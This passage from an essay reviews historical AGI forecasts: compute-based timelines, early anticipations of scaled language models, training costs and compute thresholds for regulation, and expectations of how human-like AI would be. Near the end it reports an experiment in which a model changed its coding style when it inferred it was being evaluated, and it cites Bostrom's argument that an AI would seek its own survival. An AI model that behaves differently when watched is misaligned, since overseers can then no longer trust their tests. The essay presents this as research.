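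The evidence so far favors the defenders. Scaled networks went well beyond GPT-3 without a change as large as the one Yudkowsky described, though reinforcement learning and other additions helped. But he was probably right that 2052 was too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander traces most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Later data from Epoch AI suggested 200%. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

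Together with growth in hardware and spending, the newer figures imply that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against 3.6-fold in Cotra's model. Over six years, the difference compounds to about 700-fold. Alexander cites a recalculation of a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, which gives AGI in 2030 with the newer figures. The estimate of algorithmic progress is disputed, but even if efficiency only doubled each year, effective compute would have grown about twice as fast as Cotra expected.

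### Whether the method earned its success

Alexander counts it in the model's favour that one or two corrections bring its date close to what informed people now expect. But AGI has not clearly arrived, so this only compares one forecast with others. A plausible date is also weak evidence for the brain estimate behind it, because when compute grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimate moves the date by only a few years. If training AGI takes 10¹² times as much effective compute as the best model of 2020 used, developers would reach that level in about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and in about 12 at 10.7-fold. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the estimate would move the date by about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster.

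The older forecasts benefited in the same way. Bostrom's two estimates of the brain's computing power differed a thousandfold, yet his hardware dates differed by only 11 to 16 years. Anyone who expected steady growth in computing and chose a target in this range would have predicted a date in the first quarter of the 21st century.

The forecasters were right that AI would improve as computers did and that learning would replace hand-written knowledge. Moravec's history of AI supported both claims without relying on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Legg has the best case for having reached his date by sound reasoning, because transformers, which are layered models of sequences, arrived within the ten years he had allowed for machine learning to fill the role of the cortex. He was less right that computing power would no longer be the obstacle, since these models needed enormous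 training runs. If AGI arrives in 2028, it will support his judgement about algorithms, but it won't show whether a brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second or 10¹⁷.

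## Who anticipated scaled language models before GPT-3

Moravec, Bostrom and Legg expected human-level AI to come from learning on powerful computers, but their forecasts did not suggest that a machine should learn mainly by predicting text. OpenAI announced GPT-3, which learned in just this way, in May 2020. Someone who fully anticipated this route would pass four tests:

- Learning: general ability comes from training, so people need not program it.
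- Text: predicting text is a sufficient training task.
- Scale: larger networks with more data and compute gain new abilities as well as lower error.
- Commitment: the person said so, or staked serious resources on it, before May 2020.

### Text compression as a test of intelligence

The text idea has an early source in data compression. *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, proposed measuring AI by how small a program can make a standard body of text. A good compressor predicts each next symbol and gives likely symbols short codes. If it gives the symbol that actually comes next a probability p, storing that symbol takes

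bits = log₂(1/p)

Suppose a text contains "17 × 24 = 408". A program that can predict only that a three-digit number comes next must divide its probability equally among 900 numbers, so storing the answer takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. A program that can multiply gives 408 a probability close to 1 and needs almost no bits. A program could also memorise this one answer, but no table could hold every calculation that people might write. Other predictions depend on grammar or on facts about the world. In Mahoney's example, a program must assign a higher probability to "roses are red" than to "roses are rod" or "roses red are".

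Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, extended the argument to conversation. Let P(s) be the probability that a person would write the string s. A machine that knew P for every string could answer a question q by choosing each possible answer a with probability

P(a given q) = P(qa) ÷ P(q)

where qa is the question followed by the answer. The machine's answers would follow the same distribution as a person's, so a judge could not tell the two apart. This is a good argument about a perfect predictor. It does not establish how close to perfect a real program must get before it becomes generally able, or whether anyone could train one.

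Mahoney thought a program would have to learn its knowledge, because 50 years of attempts to code it by hand, such as Cyc, had failed. But he called it an open question whether a program could learn a language from unlabelled text alone. He wanted to loosen the limits on memory and processing as hardware improved, though he argued against using more than a gigabyte of text. That is roughly what a person reads and hears in a lifetime, and about a thousandth of what GPT-3 was trained on. With much more than a gigabyte, he thought, programs could just count how often phrases occur.

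In 2006, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter funded the Hutter Prize, which is based on the same idea. It now offers a nominal €500,000 for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The prize's web page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, illustrates its purpose with a paragraph missing 12 words. A reader can fill some gaps by matching patterns, while others require grammar, counting or knowledge of the subject.

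Entrants could cheat by hiding a copy of the text inside their program, so the organisers add the program's size to the score. The Hutter Prize rules also limit memory to 10 gigabytes and ban graphics processors. A trained network of GPT-3's size is ineligible because it takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, a later critique, concludes that after 20 years the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI.

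The results also show a weakness in using compression to measure intelligence. According to the contest's home page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the next winner must get the file below 109.7 million bytes, so the record is already under 0.9 bits per character. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated from human guesses that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Small compressors have therefore reached the human range without becoming generally intelligent. The comparison is rough, since the Wikipedia file includes formatting code that is easy to compress and nobody has measured how well people predict it. But the abilities that matter most can have little effect on an average. If a multiplication like 17 × 24 occurs once in every 10,000 characters, learning to multiply saves only about 0.001 bits per character.

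### Data, larger networks and measured curves

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), three Google researchers, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They recommended unlabelled data because it was much more plentiful. The simple models could use counts of short word sequences, which Google had already published for a trillion words of web text. The researchers also described a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did poorly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions.

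That example nearly meets the scale test, but Halevy and colleagues wanted separate systems for jobs such as translation, and thought these should rely heavily on memorised phrases. They also advised against the kind of abstract representations that neural networks depend on, which have no counterpart in words.

In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) trained a network with 4.9 million parameters to predict text one character at a time. Training took about five days on eight graphics processors. They cited Hutter for the speculative idea that compressing text as far as possible requires an understanding equivalent to intelligence. Given the opening "The meaning of life is", the network continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and soon stopped making sense. But its spelling was good, its grammar was mostly sound, and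 it could close a bracket it had opened 30 characters earlier.

On Wikipedia text the network needed 1.60 bits per character, against 1.51 for PAQ, a compressor that combined many hand-chosen models. Training on a much larger sample only improved this to 1.55. Sutskever and colleagues ended by suggesting that, with billions of connections, "brute force alone" might achieve a higher standard, though they were discussing better text models rather than AGI. GPT-3 has about 36,000 times as many parameters as their network. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, where he could act on the idea.

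In November 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano coined the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI that requires no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that people would build it. He wrote that one lesson of the previous 30 years was that learning algorithms with lots of computation and data could do surprisingly well compared with approaches that required understanding how to think. He expected the training method to be reinforcement learning and did not propose text prediction. He mainly argued that safety researchers should prepare for this kind of AI because they already knew roughly what it would look like.

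In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error changed with the amount of training data. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In all four areas, error fell as a power of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase cut it by about the same fraction. Better designs lowered the error but did not make it fall faster with more data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists several earlier studies that had found similar curves. These results were good evidence that more data would keep reducing error on known tasks, but they did not show that networks would gain new abilities.

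### OpenAI and "The Bitter Lesson"

Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". By his later account, he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, such as compute, the quantity and quality of data, and a training objective that keeps working at larger scales. He has said that the memo was not specifically about language models. It became publicly known through interviews he gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 and 2026, so it does not count as a public forecast. In 2018, however, he and colleagues published an analysis showing that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing very fast.

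OpenAI presented GPT-2 in February 2019. Its developers speculated that a language model with enough capacity would begin to learn the tasks that appear in its training text, because doing so would help it predict what comes next. This idea combines the text and scale tests. The results were promising but weak. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, several times as many as the smallest version. Its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from each article.

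A month later Richard Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay on 70 years of AI research. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but later holds back progress. General methods that can use ever more computation, he argued, eventually outperform these programs by a wide margin. He named two such methods, search and learning, and took his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because the methods that succeed rely so little on what researchers know about their subject.

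Sutton's essay easily meets the learning test but does not single out text prediction. He has since questioned whether language models follow his lesson, because they depend so heavily on human writing.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei, published the scaling laws that Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected. They found that the loss of their language models fell smoothly as model size, data and compute grew, with some trends holding over a more than ten-million-fold range. They wrote that smooth gains in loss might hide major changes in what a model can do. OpenAI then trained GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2.

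### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote the best-known statement of the idea in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The strong form of the hypothesis is that, once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they only need to train larger networks on more varied data. Sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data at once.

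Gwern explains this with rough figures for how a network's predictions improve. Guessing among all 256 possible bytes takes 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5, learning spelling to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to a little under 3. At about 2 bits, the network's sentences start to mean something, and between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines. Humans predict text at about 0.7 bits per character. The remaining gap comes largely from rare, difficult cases, such as remembering that a character has died or working out what someone is plotting.

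A network at first memorises these cases, because memorising is easier. But a list of memorised sums grows with every new example, while a method for adding stays the same size. With enough varied text, the method becomes the simpler way to predict, and training favours it.

Gwern published this essay after GPT-3, so it fails the commitment test, as Gwern openly acknowledges. Gwern was very sceptical of such ideas from 2004 to 2010 and found them more plausible every year after that, but before GPT-3 still thought further scaling might be hard to justify by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters. The argument for pretraining had seemed "too much like a magic trick", because learning to reason might have required more text than exists. In the essay's question-and-answer passage, Gwern answers "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone had predicted quantitatively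 that this would happen where it did.

Gwern's *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft from a 2019 newsletter, is earlier and more useful as evidence. In it, Gwern saw a "nontrivial possibility" that networks of simple units, combined with reinforcement learning, would keep scaling to human-level abilities. The draft does not single out text as the data to learn from.

| Candidate | Learning | Text | Scale | Before May 2020 |
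|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney, 1999 and 2006 | Yes | In principle | Compute yes, data no | Yes |
| Hutter Prize, 2006 | Yes | Yes, as a measure | No | Yes, with prize money |
| Halevy and colleagues, 2009 | For single tasks | No | Partly | Yes |
| Sutskever and colleagues, 2011 | Yes | As speculation | As a possibility | Yes |
| Christiano, 2016 | As a possibility | No | Partly | Yes |
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | For single tasks | No | Lower error only | Yes |
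| Amodei's memo, 2017 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, but in private |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Yes | For language tasks | Yes | Yes |
| "The Bitter Lesson", 2019 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Gwern's draft, 2019 | As a possibility | No | As a possibility | Probably |
| Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| *The Scaling Hypothesis*, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No single text written before May 2020 fully passes all four tests. OpenAI comes closest, because the GPT-2 developers tied new abilities to text prediction, Kaplan and colleagues measured the trend, and the company then paid for GPT-3. But they did not claim in these papers that text prediction alone would lead to AGI.

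### Who also expected reinforcement learning

That restraint was sensible, since the strongest systems of 2026 also owe much to reinforcement learning. Hutter had combined prediction and reinforcement learning in theory by 2000. His ideal agent predicts its surroundings with the shortest program that fits its observations, then chooses the actions that should bring the most reward. However, such an agent is impossible to compute, and his prize covered only prediction.

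Christiano has a stronger practical claim. In 2016 he worried that reinforcement learning could train systems to maximise a reward that was easy to calculate, but that there was no ready way to train them to pursue what people actually want. The following year he, Amodei, Legg and others published a method in which people compare pairs of behaviours and a network learns from their choices what to reward. OpenAI researchers, including Christiano, applied it to a version of GPT-2 in 2019. This work anticipated later chatbots, but not the large gains from rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming.

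Sutton had spent decades on reinforcement learning but did not propose starting from a text model. In a 2020 essay, Gwern imagined a much larger model, trained on text, images and video, at the centre of an agent that would learn and plan across thousands of tasks, such as coding. Gwern judged this passage roughly right in a 2025 note, but GPT-3 had already supplied the first half of the design, a large model trained on text, when the essay appeared. The work of Mahoney, Halevy and Hestness discussed here did not give reinforcement learning a comparable role in training language models.

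### Why so few people combined the pieces

Small networks gave people little reason to expect that large ones would work. Peter Norvig, one of the three Google researchers, recalled hearing Geoffrey Hinton speak about neural networks at Berkeley around 1981. Norvig and other students built one, gave it a real problem and let it run overnight and for another day. It never found a solution, so they went back to programs based on hand-entered knowledge. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that a 2020 graphics processor could have done the same amount of computation in under a millisecond.

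Gwern's 2019 draft calls this an "epistemic trap". When computers are weak, researchers can always do better by building in what they already know, so the more general method loses every comparison. It then attracts little funding, which keeps its results poor. Someone with a huge machine might have escaped the trap, but would first have needed to run many failed experiments on it to find a network that trained well. In 2011 a careful observer could see that PAQ beat Sutskever's network and that more text hardly helped. Getting much further required both a larger network and more text.

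Language also looked unpromising. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, recalled noting in 2017 that neural networks could not handle language nearly as well as images. Games had produced much more striking results, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo beating one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Games also provide a clear score and endless practice, whereas a text predictor seemed limited to imitating the people who wrote its training text.

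OpenAI therefore pursued several lines of research. It trained teams of agents to play the video game Dota 2, taught a robot hand to handle objects, and built Jukebox, a music generator released weeks before GPT-3. Training the Dota system took about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP by OpenAI's estimate, roughly a fifth of what GPT-3 needed and far more than GPT-2. In an interview quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder, recalled that some people at OpenAI had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end before the Dota project. They were surprised that existing methods worked so well with enough scale.

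These projects assumed that simple learning methods would improve greatly with more computing power. OpenAI was much surer of this than of which task would benefit most. DeepMind also used a lot of computing power but, in Gwern's view, mainly expected to assemble AGI from separately developed parts modelled on the brain's abilities.

Finally, people could explain away each gain. GPT-3 could do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, but on most of the tests it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. nost pointed out that a larger model might just be better at guessing the task from the prompt. nost accepted that loss would keep falling and that a perfect text predictor would have most human abilities, but asked whether each real gain in intelligence would take ten times as much compute, which would be feasible,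 or 10^100 times as much, which would not.

It was a fair question in 2021, and nobody could answer it from the scaling laws known then. But nost also expected that larger models would add no fundamentally new strengths and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The agents of 2026, which prove theorems and write large programs, are strong evidence against that, although reinforcement learning also contributed to these abilities.

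### The problem of hindsight

According to Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the usual first reaction to GPT-3 was that it was a colossal waste. Half a year later, researchers were saying they had predicted it all along, and by 2022 many dismissed such results as mere engineering. Gwern had also guessed poorly, once favouring automated searches for better network designs, which turned out to be a waste compared with enlarging a standard design.

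Old remarks are also an unreliable guide because people search for them after learning which approach succeeded. Each of the 17 approaches in Müller and Bostrom's poll had supporters, and if another had succeeded, a search would have turned up its early believers instead. Goertzel and Lenat spent decades on their designs, showing more commitment than most people in the table. In a 2020 essay, Gwern names Moravec, Legg, Sutskever, Amodei and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber as the few who saw deep learning's rise coming in 2010, but the list leaves out anyone who was equally confident about a method that failed.

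One way to correct for this is to ask how many other outcomes each remark would have fitted. Sutton's lesson and Christiano's prosaic AGI would look just as good if AGI had come from agents competing in simulated worlds. A small, ingenious compressor could have proved Mahoney right. The curves that Kaplan and colleagues published were much easier to prove wrong, because a larger model could have departed from them within months, but GPT-3 did not. Kaplan and colleagues deserve the most credit for a specific prediction, though it was only about loss and covered only the next step in scale.

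The same kind of evidence also led reasonable people to the opposite conclusion. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Some readers calculated that at that rate a single run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025. They concluded that the trend would have to break and expected a slump in AI to follow. The doubling time was probably closer to 6 to 10 months, and Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the same compute could train a better model than the 2020 scaling laws implied. Both corrections made continued scaling more affordable than it had looked, but neither was available in 2018.

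## What the first AGI was expected to cost, and what training runs cost

The people who predicted a slump in 2018 thought AI would soon become too expensive to improve. Yudkowsky had expected money to matter much less than ideas.

### A few programmers and a rented supercomputer

In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. The money would support two full-time developers, Yudkowsky on the AI framework and another on the Flare programming language. With a major sponsor, the institute would grow to a couple of dozen people, including publicists and a few researchers. He thought a group that size could probably succeed given unlimited time.

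Working faster would cost more. Yudkowsky guessed that about $10 million would pay for full development teams, and he was confident of success with $100 million to $1 billion. He warned that these figures might be off by a factor of ten or more.

The budget also relied on unpaid help. Yudkowsky preferred one paid developer and a thousand volunteers to ten paid developers. He rejected venture capital because investors would probably want to keep the design private and would not accept a project that put profit second. By contrast, the companies that built the strongest models of 2026 kept their best designs private and raised money from investors and customers.

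Yudkowsky expected that if the final program needed a supercomputer, renting one for a few days would cost a couple of million dollars. Bostrom noted that the US government had ordered an $85 million machine, due in 2000, that would perform 10¹³ operations a second. Three days on that machine would have supplied 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the number used to train GPT-3.

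The Singularity Institute depended on donors and later also on its conference, which it described in 2011 as a growing source of funding. By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer insisted that the institute build the first AGI itself. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said the project did not have to be in the institute's basement.

In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". They imagined that a team much like the AGI projects of the time would build a seed AI from published work and some deep new insights of its own. He guessed that about ten more insights were needed, each as important as the modern mathematical theory of cause and effect. He argued that the brain's design could not be very complicated, because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information and at least 90%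 of that is probably junk.

Hanson replied that a mind is powerful mainly because of how much it contains. He compared a mind to New York, which people would not leave for a better-planned city in an empty desert. In 2008 he had made a similar point about Engelbart, whose team had some of the key insights about computer tools decades early. Good tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

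Yudkowsky answered that an AI could take its content from the internet and absorb it very quickly. Hanson was right that an AI would need a huge store of knowledge. Language models do get most of theirs from what people had already written, as Yudkowsky expected, but absorbing it is the expensive part, and he greatly underestimated that cost.

### Bostrom's hundred million dollars

Other routes, including brain emulation, clearly needed larger projects. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces would probably need the support of a whole industry. He was less sure about AI, which he thought might take a very large research programme, a small group, or possibly even a lone hacker.

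In a postscript from August 2000, Bostrom thought forecasters should ask how much computing power a sum such as $100 million could buy. The speed of one processor was no longer a good guide, because supercomputers were becoming faster by combining more processors.

That was far more than AI researchers were used to spending. In a passage Bostrom quotes, Moravec recalled that researchers had used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $100,000 machines by the early 1980s, and personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s.

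### What the largest runs have cost

The computing for a training run costs roughly

cost = C × r ÷ (3,600 × s)

where C is the compute in FLOP, s is the number of operations a chip actually performs each second, r is the hourly rent for a chip, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

As of July 2026, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the run used H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rented for $2 an hour, it would have taken about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $690 million. The table applies the same formula to two earlier models, using chips and rental prices typical of their time.

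| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Operations per second and hourly rent, per chip | Cost of final run | Basis and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10¹³, $1.50 | $5 million | Compute is well documented; the rent is approximate |
| GPT-4, 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴, $1.50 | $75 million | Compute is an outside estimate; OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the cost was over $100 million |
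| Grok 4, 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁴, $2 | $690 million | Compute is Epoch AI's estimate; other reasonable rents and speeds give $400 million to $2 billion |

GPT-3's team size and cost were surprisingly close to those in the 1999 plan. Its paper has 31 authors, and the final training run cost perhaps two or three times what Yudkowsky had expected to pay for a supercomputer. But GPT-3 was well short of AGI, and each later advance cost much more.

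According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. A dollar therefore bought about 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. Over six years, a developer with a fixed budget would have gained eight or nine times as much compute, while the compute used by the leading developers grew about 10,000-fold.

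Bostrom's measure works well for a fixed budget, and $100 million was about the right sum for GPT-4. But most of the growth came from developers spending more, which his measure leaves out. He noted in his original paper that even massive extra funding would increase computing power only modestly in the short term, since a machine twice as fast as the best of 1997 cost $94 million. AI developers later had much cheaper computing and far larger budgets.

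### Experiments, salaries and data centres

The final training run is only part of what a model costs. Researchers first test ideas on smaller models, and some large runs fail. The company then needs more chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The largest budget in Yudkowsky's plan, $1 billion, would cover about nine days of spending at the 2026 rate.

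Epoch AI divides the spending of three companies into research computing, other computing, staff and other costs, but cannot isolate staff costs for Anthropic. Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of $9.7 billion before items such as interest and tax. Those costs are about 14 times the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run.

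A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. It can train many models and serve millions of customers, so only part of its cost belongs to any one model. The same is true of the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some of that money reserves buildings and electricity for later years, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing happens outside the leading laboratories.

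### What high cost means for oversight

High costs limit the number of developers at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* names five laboratories that led in computing power in late 2025, and one of them, OpenAI, had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), some laboratories now plan facilities that cost far more than the laboratories earn. These laboratories therefore need outside investors.

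The facilities are also hard to hide, because a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and uses as much electricity as roughly a million American homes. Outsiders can estimate computing power from electrical capacity, as Epoch AI did when it converted OpenAI's published power capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

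Governments can count chips and write compute thresholds into law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That much compute costs about $14 million at the rental price and speed assumed for Grok 4. Regulators would have nothing comparable to measure if a few programmers were working on a theory in a basement.

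However, the number of chips a company has does not show how it uses them. Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, so it could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days and serve customers for the rest of the year. Inspectors would need records of how a company used its chips, as well as a list of its buildings.

### How quickly a billion-dollar result becomes cheap

The main argument against relying on high cost is that it may not last. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, about four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell. In January 2025, OpenAI's cheapest way to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

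The fall in this example is 750-fold, much steeper than the average, which would be about 47-fold over 18 months. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts the average fall at about 47% every quarter since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

Suppose that an AI result costs $1 billion today and its cost falls 13-fold every year. It will cost $1 million after a thousandfold fall, which takes

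ln(1,000) ÷ ln(13) ≈ 2.7 years

Slower rates give quite different answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark result falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and that better algorithms account for about threefold of that.

| Yearly fall in cost | What the rate covers | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Running a model, Roodman | 2.7 |
| 5- to 10-fold | Running a model, *The Price of Progress* | 3.0 to 4.3 |
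| 3-fold | Better algorithms alone, *The Price of Progress* | 6.3 |
| 1.49-fold | Cheaper AI chips alone, Epoch AI | 17 |

The 2.7-year figure assumes that the trend continues, that benchmark scores measure the result people care about, and that training becomes cheaper as fast as running a model does. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that Roodman's figure covers only running costs. A company can make each answer cheap by spending heavily to train a small model, or by training it on the answers of an expensive larger one. OpenAI's low price per question therefore does not mean that a newcomer could build the same model cheaply.

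Researchers disagree about how fast the cost of training falls for someone who wants to match an existing model. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that it may fall very fast. In the discussion of that post, one participant thought falls of 16- to 26-fold a year were plausible for benchmark scores, but that such scores overstate the real gain. The participant also thought threefold a year was too low.

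Even the threefold rate would weaken a law with a fixed compute threshold. After three years, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train GPT-3. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more ordinary projects.

Small developers would still be behind the frontier even as prices fall. If the cost of the largest runs keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, a new frontier run will cost about $29 billion by the time a result that first cost $1 billion costs $1 million. Total spending has also kept rising, which Axios attributes to people using more AI as it gets cheaper.

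The route that has come closest to AGI has therefore been expensive, contrary to the expectation that the first project would be cheap. A team with a much better theory of intelligence might still build AGI for less, but no such team has appeared. Later projects are much more likely to be cheap, because they can use methods, and sometimes whole models, that others have paid for. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If AGI follows the same pattern, governments that can find the first developers by counting chips may have only a few years before much smaller groups can build it too.

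## How human-like the first advanced AI was expected to be

The early risk writers expected the first advanced AI's motives to depend on how it was built. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, it would pursue that goal. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it might keep that person's motives. Whatever its goal, it would probably also seek things that help with almost any goal, such as its own survival. Only copying would bring in human motives without anyone specifying them, and Bostrom warned that the copying process or later upgrades could corrupt them.

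| Route | Source of its first motives | Expected likeness to a human mind |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | The person whose brain it copies | Very close at first, if the copy is accurate |
| Biological enhancement | Ordinary birth and upbringing | Human |
| Interfaces and networks | The people taking part | Depends on how much of the thinking the computers do |
| Seed AI | The goal its programmers give it | None required |
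| Brain-like learner | Built-in rewards and experience | Close, if it learns from human experience |

Scaled deep learning does not fit neatly into any row. Developers choose the training method, as they would for a seed AI, but most of what a model learns comes from people.

### Possible minds and likely minds

Yudkowsky expected designed AI to be unlike people, and his argument began with an explanation of why people are so alike. In an example from 2002, he supposed that a working eye needs five genes, each carried independently by a fifth of the population. Only 1 in 3,125 individuals (0.2⁵) would then have all five. A gene that helps only in combination with the others cannot spread until the others are common, so complex organs, including the parts of the brain, end up nearly the same throughout a species.

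Unlike humans, AI designs have no shared ancestry. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* that two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He pictured all humans as a tiny dot in the space of possible minds. A trillion bits can describe about 2^(10¹²) different minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. He concluded that people should not talk about what "AIs" will do as if AIs were one kind of thing.

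Bostrom added that an AI could be less human-like than an alien. An alien would at least have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or its offspring. An AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thought a simple goal like this would be easier to build into an AI than human values. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

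Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and want to do it. Bostrom replied that by intelligence he meant only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could have this skill but lack whatever else moral understanding requires, or have desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a superintelligence must be kind, but it concerns which minds are possible and gives little evidence about which ones developers are likely to build. Most printed books are readable even though most possible strings of letters are nonsense, because writers do not choose letters at random, and training does not choose minds at random either.

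### Cannell's forecast

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell (2015) expected the AIs likely to be built to be fairly human-like. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how the brain works. Yudkowsky drew on evolutionary psychologists who see the mind as a collection of specialised programs that evolved and are encoded in the genes. Cannell thought the genes supply little more than a general learning method, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits. By his estimate, 99.999% of the information in an adult mind comes from culture.

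His evidence included a ferret rewiring experiment published in 2000, similar to the earlier ones Bostrom had cited, and blind people who find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show that these people process the echoes largely in areas that normally handle sight.

Cannell reasoned that if the brain is a general learner, an AI that uses similar learning methods on similar data should by default end up in a similar part of the space of minds. He made exceptions for details such as emotions that people show with their faces. He also concluded that developers could best control what an AI became by controlling its training.

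One critic replied that brain areas specialise similarly in everyone, that people often cannot fully recover from damage to one area, and that many animals can do complicated things at birth. Deep learning also needed far more examples than a person does, which suggested that people start with more built in. Cannell answered that damage to part of a general learner destroys what that part has learned, and that small-brained, short-lived animals gain less from learning and so rely more on instinct.

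Five years before GPT-3, Cannell correctly predicted that training data would matter a great deal. He was less accurate about the kind of data. He imagined an AI growing up in a virtual world, perhaps in something like a human body, whereas language models got most of their human content from text.

That difference undermines his safety plan. Cannell wanted developers to test new AIs in simulated worlds that contained no computers, so that the AIs could not discover they were in a test. But a model trained on the web has learned about computers, AI and safety tests. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it wrote code in a certain style only during evaluations. The model then used that style when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

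### Behaviour that resembles people's

A machine can resemble people in its behavior, internal workings, strengths and goals, but one kind of likeness does not guarantee another. The 2011 Oxford poll covered only likeness to the brain, and its respondents split fairly evenly.

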